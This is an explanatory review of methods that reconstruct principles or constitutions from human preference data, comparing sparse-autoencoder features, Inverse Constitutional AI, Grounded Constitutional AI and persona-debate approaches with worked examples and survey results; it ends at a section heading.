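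An average of 67% is impressive for 32 features, but HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of choices about helpfulness and harmlessness, is a clear exception. The drop in AUC from 0.789 for the reward model to 0.647 for the full embeddings accounts for about 70% of the shortfall there, and it occurs before the autoencoder is involved. One likely cause is that the embeddings cover only the responses, while the reward model also takes the prompt as input. When Movva and colleagues added terms for how prompt and response interact, AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674. Whether a refusal is a good answer depends on the request, so omitting the prompt would plausibly hurt accuracy most on a dataset with many harmful requests.

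The results in the table are for the numerical features, not their names. Someone who applied only the 32 names to new pairs would probably predict the choices less well, because many of the names fit loosely.

The same issue affects Movva and colleagues' comparison with Inverse Constitutional AI. They took the top ten features or principles from each method on five datasets and counted how many significantly predicted choices after controlling for the other nine and for length. Of the 50 from each method, 43 of their features were significant, compared with 28 of Inverse Constitutional AI's principles. When all 20 for a dataset were in one regression, the counts were 34 and 21. But a language model had to apply the written principles to each pair, while the autoencoder's features entered the regression as precise numbers, so the test didn't measure how well the features' written descriptions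 predict choices. Inverse Constitutional AI also did better on one dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, where eight of its principles were significant in the joint regression, compared with four features.

Inverse Constitutional AI tended to produce broad principles, such as answering with creativity and clarity. It missed two of the strongest patterns in Chatbot Arena, preferences for Markdown formatting and for unsafe answers over refusals. Movva and colleagues conclude that the two methods could complement each other.

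They also ran a limited test of whether the features matched the reasons raters gave. Some raters in Community Alignment had written down why they preferred a response, and the method never used these explanations. On 5,000 pairs, a language model judged whether the rater's explanation mentioned any of the four active features. It found a match in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. For example, one rater choosing between cycling routes wrote that the list format made the plan easier to read, and one of the active features was the use of lists.

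This is encouraging, but the comparison favors the method. Active features describe how the two responses differ, and people explaining a choice will naturally mention those differences. The judge was also instructed to ignore direction, so a rater who praised a discussion of AI would count as a match for a feature named "does not discuss AI". The result suggests that raters notice many of the qualities the autoencoder's features capture, but it is weaker evidence that the weights describe the reasons for their choices.

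### Datasets and raters that disagree

Across all the datasets, raters like direct, relevant answers and generally like structure. On Community Alignment, writing narrative prose instead of a list lowers a response's chance of winning by 48 percentage points.

Many other preferences change from one dataset to the next. Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so features from different datasets are not exactly comparable. To compare the datasets, Movva and colleagues chose twelve descriptions and had GPT-5-mini apply them to 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes help a response on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it on HH-RLHF. Chatbot Arena's users strongly favour an informal tone, while PRISM's raters dislike it more than anything else on the list. Reddit users reward a critical stance that stresses negative consequences, but Community Alignment's raters penalise it.

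The datasets conflict most seriously over refusals. The strongest preference in Chatbot Arena is against refusing, which lowers a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In the pairs with the highest values for this feature, one response correctly refuses a toxic request, while the other, which users overwhelmingly choose, often complies with unsafe content. In HH-RLHF, engaging with a violent or illegal request lowers the chance of winning by 14 points. Developers often combine such datasets to train a single reward model, which then has to fit contradictory choices. They can use the refusal feature to find pairs where users preferred the unsafe response and reverse those labels before training.

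These conflicts may reflect differences in context rather than in the groups' values. The Reddit labels come from upvotes on comments, and forum readers may enjoy a joke that they would find irritating from an assistant. PRISM encouraged its raters to raise contentious topics, where a neutral tone may seem more appropriate. An extracted principle such as "select the more informal response" leaves out this context.

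Raters within one dataset disagree too. Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much each feature's weight varies from person to person. They model an individual's weight as a draw from a normal distribution with mean $\beta_j$ and standard deviation $\tau_j$. The weight on using narrative prose instead of a list varied most, with a mean of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42. Although this is the least popular feature in the dataset overall, the model estimates that 18% of raters prefer it, so a principle such as "select the response that uses lists" would be wrong for those raters.

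### From written reasons to measurable directions

Wojtowicz and colleagues consider how to infer one person's preferences from their choices. A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably likes small classes and doesn't care that Brown comes first in the alphabet. People easily infer this, but a standard Bradley-Terry model on embeddings treats every difference between two options as an equally plausible cause of the choice. With thousands of differences and perhaps 20 choices, there is too little data to determine which differences mattered.

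Language models have absorbed a good deal of common sense about why people choose things, and the method uses it to decide which differences deserve attention. It has five stages:

1. **Sampling pairs.** The system draws 100 pairs of options, some similar and some very different, according to the distance between their embeddings.
2. **Eliciting reasons.** For each pair, a language model writes five reasons why someone might choose the first option and five for the second. Its prompt asks for general tastes, such as being drawn to slow-building tension, and forbids judgments of quality such as "it has better acting".
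3. **Condensing.** The model merges the resulting 1,000 or so reasons into about 50 themes, and then into 10 or 15 named dimensions. Each runs from little of a quality to a lot of it, for example from "Not Humorous" to "Very Humorous".
4. **Scoring options.** For each dimension, the model compares pairs of options and says which has more of the quality, or that the difference is negligible. It judges each pair twice with the order swapped, and the system keeps only consistent verdicts. A separate Bradley-Terry model turns the verdicts into a score for each option. The "winner" here is the funnier film, whichever one people would rather watch.
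5. **Fitting directions.** An embedding model represents each option as 4,096 numbers. Ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large coefficients, finds the direction in this space that best predicts the scores on each dimension. The system can then place a new option on the humour scale without another call to the language model.

None of these stages uses human choices. The dimensions are a language model's guesses at what people in general might care about, and they may reflect its biases, as Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge.

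In their tests, the named dimensions captured 15.1% of what they call choice variance for moral dilemmas, 14.6% for films, 17.2% for wines and 6.2% for language-model responses. Choice variance is the variation in the embedding differences between options, not the share of people's choices that the dimensions explain. A low figure could even be a good sign, since a method that ignores irrelevant differences, such as alphabetical order, should leave out most of the variation.

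The named dimensions nevertheless worked less well for language-model responses than for the other domains. Principal components capture the most variation possible for a set of their size. The named dimensions reached between 47% and 58% of that maximum in the first three domains, but only 14% for responses. They also overlapped more, with an average independence of 0.54 (1 means no overlap), compared with at least 0.83 elsewhere. The list for responses includes conciseness, efficiency, practicality and actionability, which are hard to tell apart. The system also had only 50 responses, compared with 100 films and 300 actions from moral dilemmas.

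### Estimating one person's weights

Once the dimensions exist, the system can learn an individual's preferences. On trial $t$ it subtracts the embedding of one option from that of the other and measures the difference along the $K$ named directions. This gives a short list $u_t$, which might show that the first film is much funnier and slightly less suspenseful. The person's weights $\theta$ are the values that minimise

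$$-\sum_{t} \log \sigma\big((2y_t - 1)\,u_t^{\top}\theta\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta - \bar{\theta}\rVert^2$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, with $y_t = 1$ if the person chose the first option and 0 otherwise. The second term pulls all the weights towards zero, so that a few choices cannot produce extreme values. The third pulls them towards $\bar{\theta}$, weights derived from the person's own corrections, and $\mu$ controls how much those corrections count relative to the choices.

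After each choice, the system picks the three dimensions on which the two options differ most and states what the choice seems to imply about each, for example "You value tradition adherence". In one version, the person affirms or removes each statement. In the other, they can move it to any of five levels, which for films run from "prefer to skip" to "love". Each level has a number, and $\bar{\theta}_k$ is the average of these numbers over all the times dimension $k$ appeared.

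In an invented example, humour appears on five trials. Someone affirms two statements worth +0.4 each and removes the other three because they chose those films for other reasons. Removed statements count as zero, so the average is 0.16. The system then rescales all the averages to the same overall size as the weights it would have estimated from choices alone. Removing statements can only move a weight towards zero, whereas the five-level version lets a person say they dislike humour even though they just picked a comedy. Neither version lets people add a reason that isn't on the list.

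### Two experiments on people's corrections

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method in two preregistered online experiments, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and one with 449 choosing films. Each participant made 20 choices. A random third only made choices, another third also affirmed or removed statements, and the rest used the five levels. The main measure was leave-one-out accuracy, where the system fits the weights to all but one of a person's choices and predicts the one left out.

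For people who made choices only, the comparison was between the named dimensions and the same number of random directions. For the other two groups, it was between the named dimensions with and without the corrections. Gains are in percentage points:

| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random directions | +8.1 (p < 0.0001) | +6.8 (p < 0.0001) |
| Adding affirmed and removed statements | +4.5 (2.6 to 6.4; p < 0.0001) | −0.7 (−2.1 to 0.7; p = 0.84) |
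| Adding five-level corrections | +2.3 (0.1 to 4.5; p = 0.018) | +2.6 (0.8 to 4.4; p = 0.004) |

The ranges are approximate 95% intervals calculated from the effect sizes that Wojtowicz and colleagues report. The p-values are one-sided and corrected for multiple tests.

The most secure result is the named dimensions' gain of 8.1 points over random directions, or about 1.6 more correct predictions for every 20 choices. Random directions are a weak baseline, but the named dimensions also did better than principal components on dilemmas and about equally well on films. Readable dimensions were therefore no less accurate than the best unreadable ones of the same number, which matters for anyone who wants people to inspect the model.

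The corrections helped less consistently. On dilemmas, the simpler affirm-or-remove procedure had the larger average gain, but different people used each procedure and the intervals overlap. The gains also depend on tuning. Wojtowicz and colleagues chose $\mu$ and other settings using some participants and measured accuracy on others, which is a fair test. With the settings the website used during the experiment, corrections improved accuracy by only 1.8 and 1.1 points on dilemmas and 0.1 and 0.5 on films, and only the 1.8-point gain was statistically significant. A new application would need a pilot study to find good settings. Corrections helped most after a handful of choices and less as participants made more.

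In every group, participants on average judged the corrected model's summary of their preferences more accurate than the uncorrected model's. This preference was about twice as strong for films as for dilemmas. Even the group who affirmed or removed statements about films preferred the corrected summaries, although the corrections did not improve predictions for them at all. Perhaps they recognised statements they had already approved, or the summaries captured something about their tastes that 20 choices could not test. Either way, a person's endorsement of an extracted principle is not enough to show that it predicts their choices.

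Neither experiment involved language-model responses, the domain where the named dimensions captured the least. No one has yet tested whether corrections would help with ordinary preference data.

### What weights add to a list of principles

Weights resolve conflicts between principles, which Inverse Constitutional AI leaves to its executor. Suppose a rater's weights are +0.6 for practical advice and −0.2 for length, and the second bread response scores 1.5 units higher than the first on practical advice and 2 units higher on length. Its advantage is $0.6 \times 1.5 - 0.2 \times 2 = 0.5$, which gives it a 62% chance of being chosen. In an unweighted vote, "select the more practical response" and "select the shorter response" would cancel out.

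The calculation also uses the size of the difference between two responses, whereas a principle usually applies in the same way to a slightly longer answer and a much longer one. Each weight is also an estimate with a margin of error. The doubtful principle about formality in the earlier worked example would get a weight close to zero, with an interval that includes zero.

Zhang and colleagues build this approach into the reward model. They run a sparse autoencoder on a language model's internal activity and compute the reward as $r = \sum_i z_i w_i$, the sum of each feature's value times its weight. Anyone can then see which features produced a score and change a feature's weight. They argue that such a change doesn't affect the scores of responses without the feature, which follows from the formula because a feature with a value of zero adds nothing to the sum.

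However, a person who changes a feature's weight relies on its name to tell what they are adjusting. One of Zhang and colleagues' features is named "Calculations and programming" and has a positive weight. Two of the three example texts they show for it end with a boxed mathematical answer. The feature may respond to correct reasoning, to technical subjects or just to the way such answers end, and someone who raises its weight could be rewarding any of these.

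### What a plausible name can leave out

Labels can be too coarse to distinguish one feature from another. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines the labels that experts wrote by hand for 722 features inside two language models. The experts used only 235 different labels, and gave "plural nouns" to 101 features. A fidelity test on each feature would not reveal this, because a label can fit a hundred features equally well. The risk is smaller with 32 features, but Movva and colleagues' list for HH-RLHF still contains both "asks for clarification instead of providing substantive info/advice" and "asks for clarification when unclear about the question", which have different estimated effects.

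Features can also depend on chance, because training starts from random numbers and a different start can lead to different features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that features that reappear across such runs are easier to interpret than those that do not. Movva and colleagues trained two autoencoders on HH-RLHF and found a close match for most features, though not always an exact one. For example, one feature in the first run was about questioning the user's motives, and its closest match in the second was about asking questions or expressing confusion. An auditor might therefore worry about different chatbot behavior depending on which run they saw.

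A feature's name can be accurate and still mislead readers about why raters dislike the feature. On Community Alignment, a response that emphasises sustainability loses 34 percentage points, probably because the raters were objecting to advice that did not address the question. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of them describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. In one pair that Movva and colleagues read, the user had asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response told them to put sustainability first and consider renting. In another, a beginner wanted to build a website, and the rejected response began with the environmental impact of having one. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to mark down environmental advice everywhere, including for a user who asks how to reduce their carbon emissions.

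## Adding reasons from raters or from simulated debate

The raters who rejected advice about sustainability had reasons that their choices alone could not reveal. One remedy is to ask people for their reasons. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) extract principles from explanations that raters wrote alongside their choices, and add principles from people's general statements about how AI should behave. In *Democratic ICAI*, Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) instead have language models debate why someone might have preferred one response to the other.

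### One choice, many reasons

Bell and colleagues illustrate the problem with a pair from HelpSteer2, an open dataset for training reward models. The user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!", which contains two made-up words. One response apologises for not speaking "whatever language that is" and asks the user to rephrase in English. The rater preferred the other response, which is longer, offers help, names the two unclear words and asks for more context.

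Someone who saw only the choice would probably conclude that the rater wanted more detail, but the rater's explanation is about tone. The rater described the preferred response as considerate and open to the playfulness of the prompt. The rater called the other response "a little snarky" and found the request for English dismissive. Bell and colleagues quote the explanation with several cuts, so the rater may have mentioned other things, but a principle about detail would miss the main complaint.

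Collecting more choices does not necessarily solve this. Suppose two principles apply to every pair and favour different responses on a share $d$ of them. Wherever the principles agree, they are right or wrong together, so their accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ can differ by at most that share:

$$|a_1 - a_2| \le d$$

Suppose raters always choose the more welcoming response, and that response is also the more detailed one in 96% of pairs. "Select the more detailed response" then has an accuracy of 96%. "Select the more welcoming response" should reach 100%, but tone is harder to judge than detail. If the annotator model misjudges tone in 6% of pairs, the second principle's measured accuracy falls to 94%, and the wrong principle ranks first no matter how many pairs the dataset contains.

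Revising principles based on their mistakes has the same weakness. In ICAI+, Clifford and colleagues show a language model some pairs that a principle gets wrong and some that it gets right, then ask for a more specific version that corrects the errors and keeps the successes. A principle about detail gets the flurk pair right, so that pair gives the model no reason to revise it. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) conclude more generally that their own model of preferences points towards methods that ask people directly for their priorities.

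### How Grounded Constitutional AI works

Bell and colleagues' method, Grounded Constitutional AI, produces contextual principles from people's reactions to particular responses and general principles from the hopes and fears about AI that people have before any particular conversation. They argue that a constitution needs both, because raters have little occasion to mention what a model already does well or serious dangers that rarely arise. For example, raters who never see a chatbot reveal private information are unlikely to write about privacy.

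**Generating candidates.** For contextual principles, GPT-4.1-mini receives a HelpSteer2 prompt, both responses and the rater's justification. It is instructed to turn the justification into a generally applicable principle, leave out the specifics, and write more than one principle only if the rater clearly had several in mind. In one example, a user asks for an in-depth explanation of a topic without naming it. The preferred response describes how it will approach the explanation before asking what the topic is. The rater praises its structured, detailed plan, and the model turns this into one principle about giving a clear and detailed outline and another about using structured, specific information. Because the rater has already given a reason, the model mostly has to paraphrase it rather than guess at one, as the model that proposes principles in Inverse Constitutional AI must.

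The general principles come from PRISM, whose participants described in their own words what principles an AI should follow, whatever its task. GPT-4.1 splits each description into separate principles. Even this simple step can omit part of what a participant wrote. One participant wanted an AI to be friendly and uplifting, avoid vile or unethical responses, remember past conversations and always be respectful. The three principles that Bell and colleagues print for this person leave out respect.

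The method then groups similar candidates, using hierarchical clustering for contextual principles. The usual version starts with each principle in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters until no two are similar enough to merge. Bell and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.42. They call this a similarity threshold, but they describe 0.3 as stricter, so the number probably measures distance. Unlike the k-means algorithm in Inverse Constitutional AI, hierarchical clustering doesn't require choosing the number of clusters in advance, and it can leave an unusual principle on its own. The contextual candidates formed 622 clusters.

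For the PRISM statements, the method uses proportionally fair clustering, which Chen, Fain and colleagues introduced in a 2019 paper of that name. With $n$ statements and $k$ clusters, any $n/k$ statements are numerous enough to deserve a cluster. A set of cluster centres $X$ is fair if no such group could find another possible centre $y$ that every member is closer to. In symbols, there must be no group $S$ and centre $y$ with

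$$|S| \ge \frac{n}{k} \quad\text{and}\quad d(i,y) < d(i,X)\ \text{ for every } i \in S$$

where $d(i,X)$ is the distance from statement $i$ to its nearest centre in $X$. A perfectly fair set does not always exist, so algorithms aim for an approximation. Bell and colleagues allow up to one cluster for every three statements. Among 300 invented statements, three almost identical requests for privacy would have a claim to their own centre even if the other 297 were all about accuracy. K-means minimises the total squared distance, so it might leave those three in a poorly fitting cluster and use the extra centre to divide up the accuracy statements more finely. Bell and colleagues do not use fair clustering for the contextual principles because the number of raters who mention a concern there depends heavily on which prompts they happened to receive.

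The method has GPT-4.1 read the five principles closest to the centre of each cluster and write one that summarises them, rather than drawing one at random. When Bell and colleagues tried summarising whole clusters, the model sometimes listed everything in them at length. Using five avoids this, but the prompt also tells the model to leave out contextual details, which can be the substance of a reason. For example, an objection to being told to speak English could easily become a general call for friendliness.

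**Scoring.** An annotator model votes on each contextual principle, as in Inverse Constitutional AI, but the score is now

$$\frac{\text{correct votes}}{\text{relevant pairs} + \alpha}$$

with $\alpha = 9$, which penalises principles that almost never apply. On 1,000 pairs, a principle that applies to 90 and is right every time scores 90/99, or 0.91. One that applies to all 1,000 and is right on 700 scores 0.69. The default 10% threshold in Inverse Constitutional AI would exclude the narrow principle, so the new formula is kinder to rare concerns. But it still tests principles only against labels, so a rater's sincere reason disappears if it does not predict other people's choices.

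General principles have no preference pairs to predict, so the method ranks their clusters by the mean squared distance between members and keeps the tightest. Bell and colleagues treat tightness as a rough sign of consensus. This measure ignores how many people are in a cluster, so three statements in nearly the same words can outrank fifty that express a shared concern in different ways. The ranking also undoes much of the earlier protection for small groups, because a group with its own cluster may still be left out of the final list.

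The finished constitution has ten principles, the top five from each source. The equal split was a design choice and does not reflect how much people cared about each kind. Bell and colleagues present the constitution as a candidate that the people affected should discuss and ratify. They warn that the scores are not votes of support, because the method scores the principles before any stakeholder has seen them.

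### Two surveys with different results

For comparison, Bell and colleagues ran Inverse Constitutional AI on the same HelpSteer2 pairs. They used the same models to propose and embed the principles, set the number of clusters to 622 to match their own method, and again kept ten principles.

The baseline list is repetitive. Five of its ten principles call for detail, elaboration or explanation, and most of the others call for clarity, directness or relevance. None mentions truth, harm or fairness. The grounded list also calls for detailed instructions, and for matching the style a user requests, but it adds accuracy, impartiality, kindness and the avoidance of false or harmful information.

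The researchers recruited 101 American adults through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. They showed 51 of them both constitutions in full and asked which was better in several respects:

| Question | Grounded | Baseline | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which do you personally prefer? | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Which is better for governing AI used by the US population? | 40 | 10 | 1 |
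| Which has the stronger moral grounding? | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Which is more coherent? | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| Which could a diverse community more easily accept? | 25 | 10 | 16 |

The personal preference is clear, at 41 out of 51 (95% interval about 68% to 89%). The results for coherence and acceptability are weaker than Bell and colleagues' reported win rates of 74% and 71% suggest, because those rates exclude ties. Only about half of all participants favoured the grounded list on either question.

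Participants also explained their answers. They mentioned factual accuracy most often, in 19 explanations of personal preferences and 18 about governing AI. Bell and colleagues report that all 70 answers mentioning safety, ethics or fairness favoured the grounded constitution, although the counts in their table of themes allow at most 48 such answers. Of the 20 answers that favoured the baseline, half expected it to produce more direct responses, and five found the list shorter or easier to understand.

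The other 50 participants each rated six individual principles, three from each list, on five-point scales, without seeing a whole constitution. Each principle received about 15 ratings. The grounded list no longer had an advantage. Average personal agreement was 4.57 for baseline principles and 4.44 for grounded ones. On moral grounding, where the grounded list had been favored 43 to 2 when whole lists were compared, the averages were 3.96 for baseline principles and 3.90 for grounded ones.

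The baseline principles had higher averages on all nine measures. Bell and colleagues count only the 0.25-point difference in fairness as statistically significant, but in their table the interval for another measure, how well a principle resists distortion of its intent, also narrowly excludes zero. Some individual ratings are questionable. "Directly answer the user's specific request" scored 4.80 for fairness, while "Act impartially and without bias, upholding ethical standards in its behavior" scored 3.79. Perhaps some participants were rating how much they liked a principle, or how much they trusted an AI to follow it.

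Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. A more specific explanation is that the baseline list is repetitive. Almost nobody objects to "provide helpful, relevant information to the user", so it does well on its own. Nine similar principles add little to it, but people can notice this only by reading the whole list. Rating principles one at a time measures whether people agree with each one, not what the list leaves out. Accuracy shows the same pattern. It was the most common reason for preferring a constitution, but the principle about it ranked only tenth out of 20 in the individual ratings.

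### Reasons or extra values?

The surveys can't show that the written justifications made the difference, because the baseline had no access to PRISM. Half of the grounded constitution came from people who had been asked directly about their values, and the baseline had only choices between responses to work with. Bell and colleagues counted how often words related to six themes appeared in the two sources:

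| Theme | HelpSteer2 justifications | PRISM value statements |
|---|---|---|
| Directness | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Accuracy | 25.1% | 33.1% |
| Ethics | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Safety | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Fairness | 0.7% | 11.5% |
| Tone | 3.6% | 25.5% |

These are rough keyword counts ("kind" counts towards tone even in "this kind of answer"), but the pattern is strong. Participants cited safety, ethics and fairness in favour of the grounded constitution, but these themes are rare in the justifications and several times as common in PRISM. Bell and colleagues do not label the source of each principle, but judging by content, the ones about impartiality, kindness and avoiding harm probably came from PRISM. If so, many participants may have preferred the grounded list because of principles that did not come from raters' reasons for their choices.

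In the table, only about one justification in 28 contains any of the words for tone, so the flurk example shows how a guess can go wrong but not how often it does. HelpSteer2's raters may often have wanted detail, as the rater who liked the structured plan did. If so, the baseline's principles about detail would be repetitive but correct.

Researchers could separate the effects of justifications and PRISM statements by comparing four constitutions, built from choices alone, choices with justifications, choices with PRISM statements, and all three. All four would need the same clustering, summarising and scoring, because Bell and colleagues changed those steps too. Researchers would also need several constitutions of each kind, because the 51 participants compared only one pair of lists, and Inverse Constitutional AI can produce quite different lists from run to run.

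Even a well-controlled preference survey would not show whether the principles are faithful to the HelpSteer2 raters' reasons, because the survey participants were not those raters. Bell and colleagues also do not measure whether the grounded constitution reproduces choices that were not given to the method. They fine-tuned a model on each constitution, but any difference between those models has the same two possible sources. They acknowledge that the method should draw its reasons and values from a single population, and leave a test of this to future work.

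### Do people know why they chose?

Bell and colleagues believe that justifications bring the principles closer to the raters' "true underlying reasoning", though they accept that several constitutions may still explain the same data equally well. They did not test whether justifications have this effect, and research in psychology gives reason to doubt it.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

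Johansson, Hall and colleagues went further in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They showed people pairs of photographs of faces, asked which face was more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. On some trials, they used sleight of hand to swap in the other photograph. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of these switches. When they missed one, they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some praised details that only the face they had rejected had, such as earrings.

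A rater comparing two chatbot responses could make the same mistake. They might choose the second response because it was longer, or because it came second, and then sincerely write that it was clearer. The form of the task may also shape the explanation. The justification for the structured plan has separate headings for helpfulness and clarity, which suggests a rater working through set criteria. Such a rater may write about helpfulness because the criteria include it, even if something else decided the choice.

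Stated reasons can still be useful. Two chatbot responses usually differ in ways that a reader can see and describe, unlike identical stockings, which leave people with no good reason to give. The experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues also give some support to self-reports, because letting people remove wrong inferences improved predictions for moral dilemmas, though not for films. People's accounts can therefore contain information that their choices lack, at least on some subjects.

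Researchers could test the causes more directly by editing the rejected flurk response in two separate ways. They could remove only the request for English, or they could lengthen the response without changing its tone. If the first edit led more people to choose the response and the second did not, the rater's explanation would have good support, at least as an account of what influences people's choices in general.

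How much a mistaken explanation matters depends on the use. An auditor checking whether length influences raters would be misled if the raters sincerely but wrongly said they chose the clearer answer. The mistake may matter less to a developer training a model. If raters are swayed by length but believe they value a considerate tone, a model that learned to be considerate might serve them better than one that learned to write long answers. Written justifications are therefore more reliable evidence of what raters endorse than of what caused their choices. Principles drawn from them at least rest on reasons the raters endorsed, while a language model's guesses lack that endorsement.

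### Reasons from a debate between personas

Written justifications take time and money to collect, and researchers can't go back and ask the anonymous raters behind most existing datasets for them. Kingslin and colleagues' method needs only the raters' choices. They argue that Inverse Constitutional AI misses much of the nuance in complex decisions because it generates its explanations in a single pass.

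In Democratic ICAI, a language model takes on several personas and simulates a structured debate between them about each comparison. The debate produces competing rationales for the choice, which the method condenses into what Kingslin and colleagues call steering principles. Judges then use these principles to predict which response people preferred.

With the flurk pair, one persona might praise the longer response for its detail, while another, perhaps someone who speaks English as a second language, might object to the request to rephrase in English. Collecting several reasons makes it more likely that the rater's actual reason is among them. If one attempt had a 20% chance of naming it, five independent attempts would have a 67% chance of including it. Attempts by the same language model are unlikely to be independent, though, because the personas share the model's assumptions about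 people.

Even if the right reason is among the candidates, the method still has to select it. The debate has no access to the rater, so it can't determine whether detail or tone decided the choice. Selecting rationales by how well they predict labels can still favor greater detail when the rater's reason was a more welcoming tone, as in the example with 96% overlap. Selecting them by persuasiveness favors whichever one a language model rates most convincing.

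The choice of personas also influences which reasons come up. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues had language models debate 131 moral dilemmas about relationships, using personas that differed in age, gender, country, social class, ideology and personality. The personas affected the models' opening positions and the debates' outcomes. Whoever writes the personas for a debate about preference data therefore has some control over the resulting constitution.

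Debate may also add less variety than it appears to. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) studies a different task, in which language models draft a constitution and personas debate the proposals. Debate did not change how novel the final document was. One persona, the Hegemon, was meant to oppose the others, but two of the six model families failed to maintain it at all. Even when models did maintain it, the Hegemon's views appeared in the debate but not in the final document. A method that condenses a debate about preferences could lose minority rationales in a similar way.

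### Results on creative writing

Kingslin and colleagues tested the method on creative work, where people often weigh several qualities against each other. One benchmark, MuCE-Pref, is named after MuCE, a dataset of human preferences on creative tasks. According to *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), which introduced MuCE, the dataset contains more than 200,000 human responses and ratings from over 30 psychological tests of creativity. The same paper trains models to balance novelty, diversity, surprise and quality, all of which can lie behind a single choice. The other benchmark, LiTBench, consists of pairs of stories from Reddit and uses readers' votes to determine which story is preferred.

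Many of the readers who voted for a story may never have seen the one it is paired with. Voters may also have liked different things about the story, such as the plot or a joke in the last line. Because no single person made the comparison, a debate has no single set of reasons to recover. At best, its rationales could describe what tends to make stories popular.

The method applies its principles through two kinds of judge, a language model and a decision tree. A program builds the tree from labelled examples as a series of simple questions. In an invented example, a tree might first check which story the originality principle favours and, only if it is the first story, check whether the coherence principle favours the second. Such a tree can represent a preference for originality that applies only when a story makes sense, which a simple count of principles cannot. Readers can also inspect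 the tree to see how the principles led to a prediction.

Kingslin and colleagues report that, averaged across the creative tasks, their method predicted choices better than earlier methods based on principles and better than deliberative prompting, in which a model reasons about a choice before making it. The method may still do worse on some of those tasks. Better prediction is also evidence that the principles fit the labels, but it doesn't establish that they were the readers' reasons. A decision tree with a richer set of principles can use any that correlate with the choices, including ones no reader considered.

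Kingslin and colleagues also report that language models acting as annotators preferred the new constitutions. A language model may well favour principles written in the style that language models produce, or rate a longer, more elaborate list as more accurate when it isn't. The preference would be stronger evidence if it came from people, especially those who made the original choices. The workshop abstract for *Democratic ICAI* calls the result "a more coherent and reliable foundation for aligned model behavior", a stronger claim than approval from language models can support.

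### Checking invented reasons against collected ones

Reasons collected from raters and reasons generated in a simulated debate can lead to the same principle, but they can be wrong in different ways. A rater may misreport what caused a choice, but the explanation is still evidence about the person who read both responses and chose between them. A simulated persona's explanation is a hypothesis about people in general. It may be a very good one, because language models are trained on many human explanations, but nothing in the debate connects it to the rater who made the choice.

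The advantage of invented reasons is their range. A persona can raise an objection that a hurried rater noticed but did not write down, and researchers can run a debate on any dataset, including old ones. Debate is therefore useful for suggesting what to look for, provided that someone checks the suggestions against people's own explanations.

*The Human Creativity Benchmark* offers data for such a check in creative work, since it collects comparisons from creative professionals together with their written rationales. Researchers could run a persona debate on the same pairs, leaving out the rationales, then count how often the professional's stated reason appeared in the debate and how often it appeared in the final constitution. A much higher count for the debate would mean that later steps were discarding professionals' reasons that the debate had produced.

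The benchmark also separates best practices that professionals share from matters of taste on which they legitimately differ. Two designers may choose opposite images for defensible reasons. A simulated debate would generate both reasons, but only asking the designers would also show who held each one.

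## What changes when a different model or voting rule applies the same principles

Principles can be extracted from choices, written justifications or simulated debates, but something still has to apply them to choose between two responses. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford and colleagues kept the principles fixed and changed the method of combining them, then changed the model that interpreted them. Each change altered roughly a quarter of the answers. They conclude that reconstruction accuracy depends on both the constitution and whatever applies it, and that researchers should evaluate the two as one system.

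### Three roles

Clifford and colleagues distinguish three roles: the discoverer proposes principles, the annotator model votes on each one, and the executor uses the whole list to make the final choice. Each role can go wrong on its own, which is easy to forget when one language model fills all three.

Executors come in two kinds. A language-model judge reads the constitution and both responses, then answers directly without using the annotator's votes. An explicit executor combines those votes by a fixed rule, so anyone with the votes can check its answer by hand.

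A list of principles does not specify which principle wins a conflict, whether several weak principles outweigh a strong one, or what to do when none applies. Older logical rules have a built-in way of combining considerations, but a list of English sentences leaves this to the model or voting rule that applies it.

### A pair on which the principles conflict

In an invented example, a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. The first response is a cheerful list of six numbered steps, one of which is to soak the jumper in bleach. The second is a plain sentence recommending cold water and a detergent made for wool. The constitution has three principles, ranked by how well they did in testing:

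| Principle | Accuracy in testing | Vote on this pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Select the response that gets straight to the point | 70% | second response |
| 2. Select the response that uses numbered steps | 55% | first response |
| 3. Select the friendlier response | 55% | first response |

Majority vote picks the first response, two votes to one. Priority vote uses only the first principle on the list that applies, so it picks the second response.

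A weighted vote could settle which of them is right. If the principles make their mistakes independently, the best weight for a principle with accuracy $a$ is $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$. That gives the first principle a weight of 0.85 and the other two 0.20 each, so the second response wins by 0.85 to 0.40. If all three principles were 60% accurate, their weights would be equal and majority vote would be the better rule. The finished constitution doesn't include the accuracies needed for this calculation.

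A language-model judge could choose either response. It might in effect count the principles that favor each one, or give the most weight to the first principle. It might also pick the second response because bleach ruins wool, which no principle mentions. That would be a good reason, but a reader who saw only the constitution and the choice would probably attribute the choice to the principle about getting to the point.

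### How judges handle conflicting criteria

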